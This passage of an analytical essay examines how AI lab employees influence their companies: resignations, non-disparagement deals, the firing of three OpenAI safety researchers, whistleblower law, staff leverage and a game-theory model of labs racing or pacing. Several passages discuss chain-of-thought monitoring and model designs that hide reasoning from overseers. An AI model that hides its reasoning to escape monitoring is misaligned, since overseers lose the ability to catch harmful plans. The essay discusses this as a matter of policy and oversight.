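In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to a failing organisation, which are objecting from within (voice) and leaving (exit). Managers can learn from an objection exactly what is wrong, but they can ignore it, especially if they are sure the objector will stay. A departure is harder to ignore, but on its own it doesn't show managers what to fix. Hirschman also saw that the people who care most about quality may leave first, and the organisation then loses its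 strongest critics.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, which discouraged them from explaining publicly why they had left. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. This kind of non-disparagement agreement goes further than a confidentiality agreement because it forbids even criticism based only on public facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI's leaders would behave responsibly as they approached AGI, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million at risk. The news site Vox then published the terms, and OpenAI backed down.

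Kokotajlo also helped to organise the 2024 letter in which 13 current and former lab employees complained about confidentiality agreements. Published that June as "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", it asked companies for four things:

- an end to agreements that forbid criticism over risks
- an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert body
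- a culture in which staff may criticise in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported OpenAI's reply that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee. But Fortune (2024) had noted a week earlier that the committee included the chief executive, Sam Altman, so an employee worried about Altman's priorities would have been appealing partly to Altman. Employees had reason to worry, because Jan Leike, who had led work on controlling future systems, had just resigned, complaining that "safety culture and processes" had lost out to "shiny products". Altman left the committee that September.

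Platformer thought the signatories had given few details. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the press was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signatories could reasonably answer that their contracts stopped them from saying more, but an outsider couldn't check this, since someone with nothing damaging to reveal could say the same.

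OpenAI had backed down on the non-disparagement terms before the letter appeared, so the letter did not cause that change. The threat to people's equity had angered many employees who had no particular view on AI risk, and the company could drop it without delaying a product. It was much harder for any company to rule out retaliation after an authorised leak of secrets, and OpenAI did not do so in its reply.

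El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) lists 11 cases before September 2026 of people leaving OpenAI or Anthropic with public criticism, eight of them in 2024. All but one had left OpenAI. These departures may have weakened the critics who remained, as Hirschman would have expected. A former senior employee told Obsolete (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*) that at one point only one person in a safety-focused role at OpenAI had any power.

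### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He wrote that the companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not claim it was fake. He also said that researchers who could see the danger carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

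Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately", as quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that other colleagues called Coxon's posts "broadly accurate". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

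In terms of the five steps, Coxon's concern easily reached people with authority, and his colleagues could endorse it without apparent penalty. It is less clear that he changed a decision. That month Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown and promised to let outside evaluators check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments. But Amodei had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, and at the end of August the nonprofit METR had published its report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Coxon himself called "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". Amodei may have been responding to the same events as Coxon rather than to Coxon. The resignation probably did more for publicity, since paddo counted 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation drew in 2024.

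Anthropic's tolerance also had a limit that nobody tested. Coxon and Hubinger stated opinions about risk, but neither disclosed how an unreleased model worked. A few weeks later, three OpenAI researchers lost their jobs in a dispute over that kind of information.

### Three firings at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI. All three had co-written a 2025 paper on chain of thought, the working notes that a reasoning model writes before it answers. People can use these notes to spot an AI system planning something harmful. In the paper, they urged developers to preserve the notes, since a new design could let models do more of their reasoning internally, where nobody can read it.

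A Wall Street Journal investigation, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that in the summer of 2026, staff at several labs discussed efforts to build more opaque models of this kind. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to hold back from building them. Balesni shared it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, then helped write a similar proposal and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it and removed company secrets first.

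Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak wrote to him through OpenAI's systems and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Inside OpenAI, Korbak argued that METR was getting too little access. A vice-president wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives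 the date as 1 October.

The researchers say they received no written reasons and that the spoken reasons differed. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and added that "talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni said he had heard that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's inbox. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and ignored her request to remove it. She also says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

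On 8 October they published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI" until the week before. They asked the company to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to stand by its promise to admit outside safety assessors.

OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a note that Financial Express printed in full. They wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns. They also agreed with the researchers that preserving monitorability needed an industry-wide commitment, and said that contracts with outside assessors were nearly ready. A spokeswoman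 later told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the firings. She also said that Wang's access to the inbox was not itself the problem.

### What nobody outside can settle

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast and wants staff to object more loudly, thinks the stated reasons were probably a pretext. He finds them weak and is suspicious that they differed for three people fired at the same time. That is some evidence of a pretext, but a single leak inquiry could also uncover a different breach by each person, and companies often say little about dismissals in case they go to court.

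Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that in April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on controlling superintelligent systems, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he had earlier criticised the company's security in a memo. OpenAI may be punishing critics, but safety researchers also have more reason than most colleagues to talk to outsiders, so even an impartial search for leaks would implicate them more often.

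Separating these explanations would require knowing how OpenAI treated similar breaches by people who had not criticised it, including whether others in the same inquiry used Signal and kept their jobs. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled or whether it believes that any of them was The Information's source. Balesni was unsure of the motive. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as half hoping for "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

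On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman what the researchers had shared, with whom, why that justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they gave him until 13 November to answer. They also complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier letter had left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

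### What whistleblower law covers

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that someone has broken the law. They don't cover reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal, which includes much of what worries lab employees. For instance, an engineer may think that a company is monitoring a model too loosely during tests but be unable to name a law that requires more. Sayidali and colleagues say that state laws generally have this gap, except New York's.

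California narrowed the gap with SB 53, a law on frontier developers that took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it what the company is doing about the report.

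The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated the statute or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic" risk. A catastrophic risk is one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Hugging Face break-in killed nobody, so an employee who had foreseen exactly what happened would have had to argue that it was a sign of something far worse. Someone like Coxon, who trained models and did not assess their risks, might not be covered.

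The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it with bipartisan support in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no 50-casualty threshold. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

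Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical language in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. In late September Grassley tried to pass the act itself by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The act was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. The draft Great American AI Act would also protect whistleblowers, but supporters of state regulation would have to accept a three-year override of state rules on AI development, as Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI* (2026) explains.

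Even under a broad law, an employee can have trouble proving why she lost her job. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell why she was fired. SB 53 helps somewhat. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her even if she hadn't made the report.

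It is doubtful that either measure would help Korbak and Balesni much. Their warnings to managers about opaque models might count as protected reports if they believed the danger was great enough. But OpenAI's stated complaint is about sensitive information, and the dispute is mainly about messages to people at private nonprofits. SB 53 protects reports to officials and superiors, so an employee who shares too much with an auditor has to rely on her employer's rules.

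### Secrecy and silence

AI companies have good reasons to keep secrets, and some of those reasons concern safety. The employees who complained for years about OpenAI's security wanted tighter controls on information. Their fear of spies looked more plausible in October 2026, when prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. Publicising a technique that makes models both stronger and harder to monitor may also prompt rivals to copy it, a worry that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, raised after The Information's story. A company that can't trust its staff will also tell fewer of them what it is building, and may leave out its safety researchers.

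In this case, the confidential information was about the hazard itself. Whether a new design hides a model's reasoning is commercially valuable information, but outsiders also need it to judge how well anyone can supervise the model. A rule that protects all information about model designs therefore keeps some of the most important safety questions inside the company, where the people who decide them also have a release date to meet.

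The firings could discourage other employees whatever OpenAI's motive was. Staff who don't know which act got their colleagues fired can't avoid just that act, so they may avoid outside researchers altogether. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is not a neutral witness, and Edmondson's hospital study suggests outsiders would struggle to measure the effect, because frightened employees file fewer complaints. Some people did keep talking, and a month after the firings Reuters published its account of OpenAI's security failings, citing five unnamed people. If employees stop trusting approved channels, more of their concerns may reach the public through reporters, with less protection for the company's secrets.

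Clear rules, set in advance, would reduce the conflict. Korbak wants companies to spell out how staff may deal with auditors. OpenAI's research leaders say clear policies already existed, while the researchers say the company was making up its procedures as the break-in inquiry went along. Anthropic tried to set such rules beforehand in October 2026, when it gave METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, internal tools and systems. Anthropic's employees are supposed to share information with METR, except in certain categories that the company considers especially likely to leak. Model architectures are one of these categories. An Anthropic researcher who thought a new design was hiding a model's reasoning would therefore still need permission to tell the auditors about it.

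## What gives staff power over company policy

Staff have leverage over company policy to the extent that they can harm the company by leaving, refusing work or speaking out. An employee may be free to object and still have no effect on the decision, because managers who disagree with her have a reason to change course only if ignoring her would have bad consequences for them.

In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk reviewed six years of campaigns by researchers and other tech workers, and argued that AI researchers had a good deal of power over company policy. He used a measure of bargaining power from labour economics, based on how much a side can make the other lose by failing to agree and how well it can bear its own losses. AI products need constant upkeep, so a company can't run for long with few staff, and new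 researchers take a long time to train because a doctorate in machine learning takes four to six years. Companies that sell to the public also fear bad publicity. But few tech workers belonged to a union, and confidentiality agreements limited what they could say.

Managers facing a threat of mass resignation can multiply the cost of losing the staff by the chance that they leave, then compare the result with the cost of giving way. Suppose staff want their company to drop a contract worth $10 million, and losing them would cost $200 million. If managers put the chance of an exodus at one in ten, the expected loss is $20 million, so dropping the contract is cheaper. If the contract is worth $100 million, the same threat fails because giving way would cost more than the expected loss.

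Four conditions therefore favour staff:

- Their skills are scarce, so the company can't quickly replace them.
- They coordinate. One resignation creates a vacancy, but a hundred can close a project.
- They have credible alternatives, such as another job, so managers believe that they would go.
- They demand something the company can grant, at a price it can bear.

Belfield's examples are mostly successes, and a campaign that fails in an internal chat channel rarely leaves a public record. His survey therefore can't show how often staff leverage works, but later cases test the conditions he described.

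### Google's weapons pledge

Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, became public in March 2018. About 3,000 employees signed a letter against it in April, and several resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew its Maven contract. It also published AI principles in which it promised not to work on weapons or on surveillance that broke international norms. That October it dropped out of the bidding for a large Pentagon cloud contract.

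Google could meet the main demand by letting the Maven contract lapse, and the contract was small for a company of Google's size. Google's engineers could also easily find other work. But the company soon had another controversial project, a censored search engine for China called Dragonfly. According to Belfield, two employees who circulated a letter against Dragonfly complained that fighting one project at a time was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

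Google deleted the weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, defended the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI, according to NewsGhana's *Hundreds of Google Staff Demand CEO Block Pentagon's Classified AI Access*. The pledge staff had won was company policy, so Google could change it without outside approval. To keep it, staff would have had to put the same pressure on the company again when it wanted to change the policy.

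They tried the next year, when Google was negotiating to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. On 27 April 2026, more than 560 employees asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work because they would have no way to see or stop harmful uses. The Irish Times' *Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use* (2026) reports that DeepMind staff coordinated the letter and that about a third of the signatories stayed anonymous. More than 600 employees had soon signed, including more than 20 directors and vice-presidents, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026).

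EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that, four days after the letter, the US government named Google as one of eight companies with agreements covering AI on classified networks.

Some opponents of the deal then quit. A Google director left in June, saying that management had lost its moral compass (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned publicly in July. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he tried to build internal pressure against signing and lobbied the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, over lunch. He also proposed a framework that nobody evaluated. The engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over the same military work (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

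The threat was weaker in 2026, with about a fifth as many signatures from a much larger workforce. Google also had more to lose by refusing. It was rebuilding its defence business, and the Pentagon had asked for $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in its 2026 budget. Google's managers had also just seen the government punish Anthropic for insisting on limits. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal departments to stop using its chatbot. We can't tell whether the weaker threat or the higher stakes mattered more, but either would have made Google less likely to give way.

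### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

The largest display of staff power at a frontier developer was a campaign to reinstate a chief executive, not a demand for caution. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed a letter in which they threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. By Tuesday evening all but about 20 had signed, and OpenAI announced his return that night.

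All four conditions held. OpenAI could not replace its whole workforce, staff acted together, and the board could grant the demand in a day. Staff also had somewhere to go together, which hundreds of people threatening to quit at once usually don't, because Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave. Fortune (2023) concluded that this forced the board to act.

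According to the staff letter, directors had said that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. A board that believed this might have accepted any ordinary loss. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft en masse, the research would have continued there, so the board had little to gain from holding out.

We can't infer what employees privately thought from the fact that nearly all of them signed. The first signatories took a risk, but by Tuesday so many had signed that it was risky not to. The crisis also endangered a planned sale of employees' shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so staff had money at stake. Others may have sincerely believed that keeping OpenAI together was the safest course.

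The board never publicly accused Altman of a particular safety failure, so the letter wasn't a vote against safety. But the directors held the formal power to overrule him on behalf of OpenAI's charitable mission, and most of them left under the deal that brought him back.

Safety staff had no comparable leverage six months later. Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger announced their departures within days of each other in May 2024, but they acted individually and made no common demand. Fortune reported that Krueger suggested the company was sowing divisions among its teams. OpenAI broke up the group that Sutskever and Leike had led, and Leike joined Anthropic.

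### OpenAI's staff and their president's money

In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposed state regulation of AI. Super PACs are US committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The couple were to give Leading the Future another $25 million in 2026, and had also given $25 million to a super PAC supporting Trump.

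By February 2026, some employees thought the gifts were larger than OpenAI's business interests required. A consumer campaign called QuitGPT was also urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*. That month Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, told staff in a memo that the company itself would not fund super PACs. *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* (Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should transcend partisan politics.

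After the memo, employees still pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future, one employee told Transformer, a news site about AI policy. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that staff had also complained about OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability.

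On 1 June OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave staff a preview that day, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). The company wrote that no outside political group "speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views", that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that political groups should not use astroturfing (passing off a paid campaign as a grassroots one). One technical researcher was pleased to have something to show congressional staff.

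About ten days later, Brockman told employees on Slack that he felt terrible about the distraction the super PAC had caused and had "no plans to donate more at this time". The public learned of this only on 30 September, when The New York Times reported it (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

Meanwhile, some staff had begun funding the other side. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up by tech workers and unions to counter groups like Leading the Future, launched in June with a $5 million budget (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). By mid-July, seven current OpenAI employees had given it more than $215,000, including $200,000 from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer. He said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against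 Their Own President*).

These gifts mattered to Guardrails Alliance, which had raised only about $742,000 by the end of June, about a hundredth of what Leading the Future had raised. The employees could not match their president's money, but their gifts were as much a way to tell voters and legislators that people who build AI want it regulated as a way to buy advertisements.

OpenAI also changed its position on state laws. It dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill and endorsed SB 315, a much stronger transparency bill in the same state. It later gave last-minute backing to a California bill on independent audits.

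### Did the staff cause the change?

Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that staff researchers say they helped push OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. A company spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that OpenAI's policy positions ultimately depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast capabilities are advancing. Others close to the companies said that executives had adapted to a political backlash and preferred to shape regulation because they expected some anyway.

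Leading the Future had expected Brockman's second $25 million by the end of March, so the gift was already late when employees confronted Lehane in May. The meeting can't have caused the delay, though employees' earlier unease may have contributed to it. Employees' gifts to Guardrails Alliance didn't cause Brockman's decision either, because the group launched about a week after his Slack message.

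Even so, staff pressure is the best explanation of the June statement, which answered the question employees had asked Lehane a few weeks earlier. Brockman also gave the effect on colleagues as a reason for regret in his message, though he would probably have said that in a note to colleagues anyway. Advances in AI don't explain either document well, since a more capable model has no obvious bearing on who should fund a super PAC.

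OpenAI's account fits the state bills better. Executives who expect much stronger systems might reasonably want stricter rules without any employee persuading them. But OpenAI went from supporting a liability shield to endorsing a much tougher bill within weeks, before the July break-in at Hugging Face. Gradual progress in AI doesn't explain that timing unless something in those weeks changed executives' minds.

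Leading the Future's behaviour supports the political explanation. It had no elite researchers to retain, yet it endorsed New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers, after spending millions to oppose the law's co-author. A sister organisation endorsed SB 315 after it passed. Both groups may have been responding to the same public mood as OpenAI. They may also have been following OpenAI, in which case staff pressure could have influenced them indirectly.

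The two pressures are also hard to separate because each strengthened the other. Researchers' complaints gave reporters a story, and the boycott let employees argue that Brockman's donations were bad for business. An issue on which staff wanted stricter rules and voters were indifferent would be a better test of staff power. The dispute over Google's deal with the Pentagon, which the staff lost, may come close.

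OpenAI's concessions also required little sacrifice. The statement demanded little of the company, and Brockman met the demand about his donations by keeping $25 million. Leading the Future still had his first gift and another $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. In October it was spending to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

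Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* casts doubt on whether the statement changed minds in Washington. It quotes Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, as saying that congressional offices treat the super PAC's wishes as OpenAI's. Lehane had advised on setting up the super PAC, although OpenAI says he is no longer involved. The switch on state bills matters more than the statement, because a company's support can help pass a law that also binds its rivals.

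Anthropic's staff had no such fight. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found that chief executive Dario Amodei had given $1 million to Public First, which favours stricter rules, and that five of his employees had given it a combined $2.2 million. Employees who agree with their chief executive may have plenty of leverage, but outsiders won't see them use it.

### An unreliable negotiating partner

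Some officials dislike researchers' current influence. Curi reports that policymakers are frustrated with AI companies that switch between opposing and supporting a proposal. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which no longer led on policy. Researchers had also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. A White House official disagreed about OpenAI, calling it an incredible partner and citing the safety accord it signed in September.

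In 2020, Belfield described staff as a veto player, meaning someone whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In his view, the Pentagon and Google's managers had approached military AI as a negotiation between the two of them, and then discovered that staff were a third party. An official who makes concessions to a chief executive now has to wonder whether the company's scientists will accept the result.

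The complaint deserves some weight even from people who side with the researchers. Officials have less reason to offer a lab anything if it can't promise to keep its side of a bargain, whether on safety or defence contracts. But a deal may fail anyway if researchers refuse to carry it out. The anonymous critic was also close to an administration that had tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws, so the critic may partly have objected to the position OpenAI ended up taking.

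Staff can also ask for something no company can deliver alone. In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, employees at several labs urged executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed. Some formed the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Altman told employees OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Organising across companies gives staff a stronger voice, but Altman could not make his rivals agree, and companies feared that such an agreement would break antitrust law.

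### How staff could lose their leverage

Stock gives researchers a financial reason to stay with their employer and avoid conflict. A researcher who resigns before a public offering may forfeit unvested stock, and one who wins a long delay to a profitable model may lower the value of her own shares. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning to go public, so many employees had this incentive. Once they can sell their shares, the effect may reverse, because a rich researcher can afford to quit or finance a campaign. Daniel Ziegler of Anthropic has already given $790,000 to a committee that supported the RAISE Act's co-author, according to Mission Local.

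Companies can also hire replacements from one another. In June 2026 OpenAI recruited Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the design behind most language models, from Google. Exame's *OpenAI contrata lenda do Google e ex-assessor de IA de Trump* (2026) reports that Google had brought him back two years earlier through a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it access to his start-up's technology. Competition for such people makes a threat to leave more credible, because a rival will hire them at once. But leaving does little to slow AI development, because the researcher usually continues similar work elsewhere.

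Managers can dismiss people too, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers in October 2026. Firing a few people harms a company much less than losing a whole team.

Automation could weaken staff more than any of these. Belfield's argument assumed that an AI company can't operate with very few staff, which may stop being true if AI systems take over most research and engineering. Belfield also thought that researchers' bargaining power might fall as more people trained in AI, unless demand grew just as fast. So far demand seems to have grown faster. Curi reports that companies offered the most sought-after researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025.

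Automation may increase researchers' leverage before reducing it. While AI systems still need expert direction, each remaining researcher may oversee more work and be harder to replace. A strike by a few dozen of them could then do more damage than one by hundreds today. Their leverage would fall sharply once the systems could work without them, or once managers believed so, because a threat to leave works only if managers expect it to hurt the company. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter on automated research therefore have a practical reason to seek binding commitments while their employers still need them.

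## Competition between developers and whether commitments hold

When staff ask a frontier developer to slow down, its executives usually answer that a rival would take the lead. Employees who want a slowdown often agree, and said so in their letter of July 2026. The argument has four premises:

1. A developer that slows down alone falls behind.
2. Falling behind does serious harm to the company, and to everyone else if less careful people take the lead.
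3. Rivals won't slow down just because one company does.
4. Developers can't hold one another to an agreement, because none of them can check what the others are doing or punish a cheat.

If all four are true, each company should carry on at full speed until a government restrains them all.

### How well the premises hold up

Short pauses have not put any developer out of the race. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and still began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. On 30 November Anthropic said it would start training its next model at least six weeks late. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't expect the delay to ruin the company. No leading developer has tried pausing for a year, and a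 pause that long may well put a developer out of the race.

When an AI company falls behind, the harm to the public depends on who takes the lead. OpenAI and Anthropic can each believe that the other is less careful, but at most one can be right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends staying near the front as part of a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure leads its rivals to copy them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Amodei also accepts that a company can do this from second place (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If so, dropping to second may cost a careful company a lot of money but do much less harm to the public.

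The premise is stronger when the rival is Chinese. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, as Axios reported. Amodei replies that the United States can slow China by other means, such as restricting exports of advanced chips, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. If he is right, American companies can pause without falling behind, as long as the pause is shorter than their lead.

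Rivals do copy one another's safety measures, at least the easy ones. In September, Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators, and Sam Altman made a matching promise the same day. Amodei also says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. But letting in evaluators doesn't slow training. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down, then said that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public but that research was unlikely to slow. Mowshowitz adds that rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its safety practices.

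Checking is easier than people who make this argument assume. In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the nonprofit METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR was studying the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally, not how fast each company was training new models. Still, four rivals accepted the same inspector, though they gave it no power to punish them.

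### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies, A and B, each decide whether to pace their development or race. The payoffs below are invented. A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing therefore earns A one point more whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paced.

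Now suppose someone fines a company 2 points for racing, but detects racing only with probability *p*. The expected fine is 2*p*. Against a rival that paces, racing is now worth 4 − 2*p* and pacing is still worth 3. Against a rival that races, racing is worth 1 − 2*p* and pacing is worth 0. In both cases, pacing pays better when *p* is greater than 0.5. If *p* is 0.6, a company that races against a pacing rival earns 2.8, less than the 3 it would earn by pacing.

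More generally, to deter racing, the chance of detection has to exceed the gain from racing divided by the fine. With a fine of 10 points, a company breaks even at a one-in-ten chance of detection. With a fine of less than 1 point, it still gains by racing even if the inspector catches every cheat. An inspector who can only publish findings therefore changes a company's behaviour only if bad publicity hurts the company more than racing helps it.

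Companies can also punish each other for racing if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each promises to pace until the other races, and then to race forever. A company that races first gains one point now and loses two in every later round. If each can see what the other did, pacing is worthwhile even without a fine, as long as a company values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But the threat won't deter a company that expects the next model to decide the race for good. This is one reason recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, makes restraint harder.

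The game leaves out several things that matter in practice:

- A developer abroad may be beyond the inspector's reach. The two companies would still pace to avoid the fine, but they would lose ground to the foreigner and have a strong reason to lobby against the fine.
- There are more than two developers. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of keeping an agreement, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%.
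- People disagree about the risk. A company that fears its own system might value racing alone at 2 instead of 4. It would then prefer to pace if its rival paced, but would still race if its rival raced. If the rival holds the original, less worried view, it will race, and so will the worried company.

Roussel and colleagues add the risk of catastrophe to a similar game between two states. They assume, based on surveys of researchers, that racing carries a 15% risk of a disaster that harms both. If the states think the disaster would be bad enough compared with the prize for winning, both pause out of self-interest. If they think it less serious, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. In between, both would pause in some cases if they trusted each other, while in others the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up. The results depend on payoffs that nobody can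 measure, and the model covers governments, not companies. But the finding about near-equals is worrying for OpenAI and Anthropic, which have repeatedly overtaken each other.

### OpenAI's 20% for Superalignment

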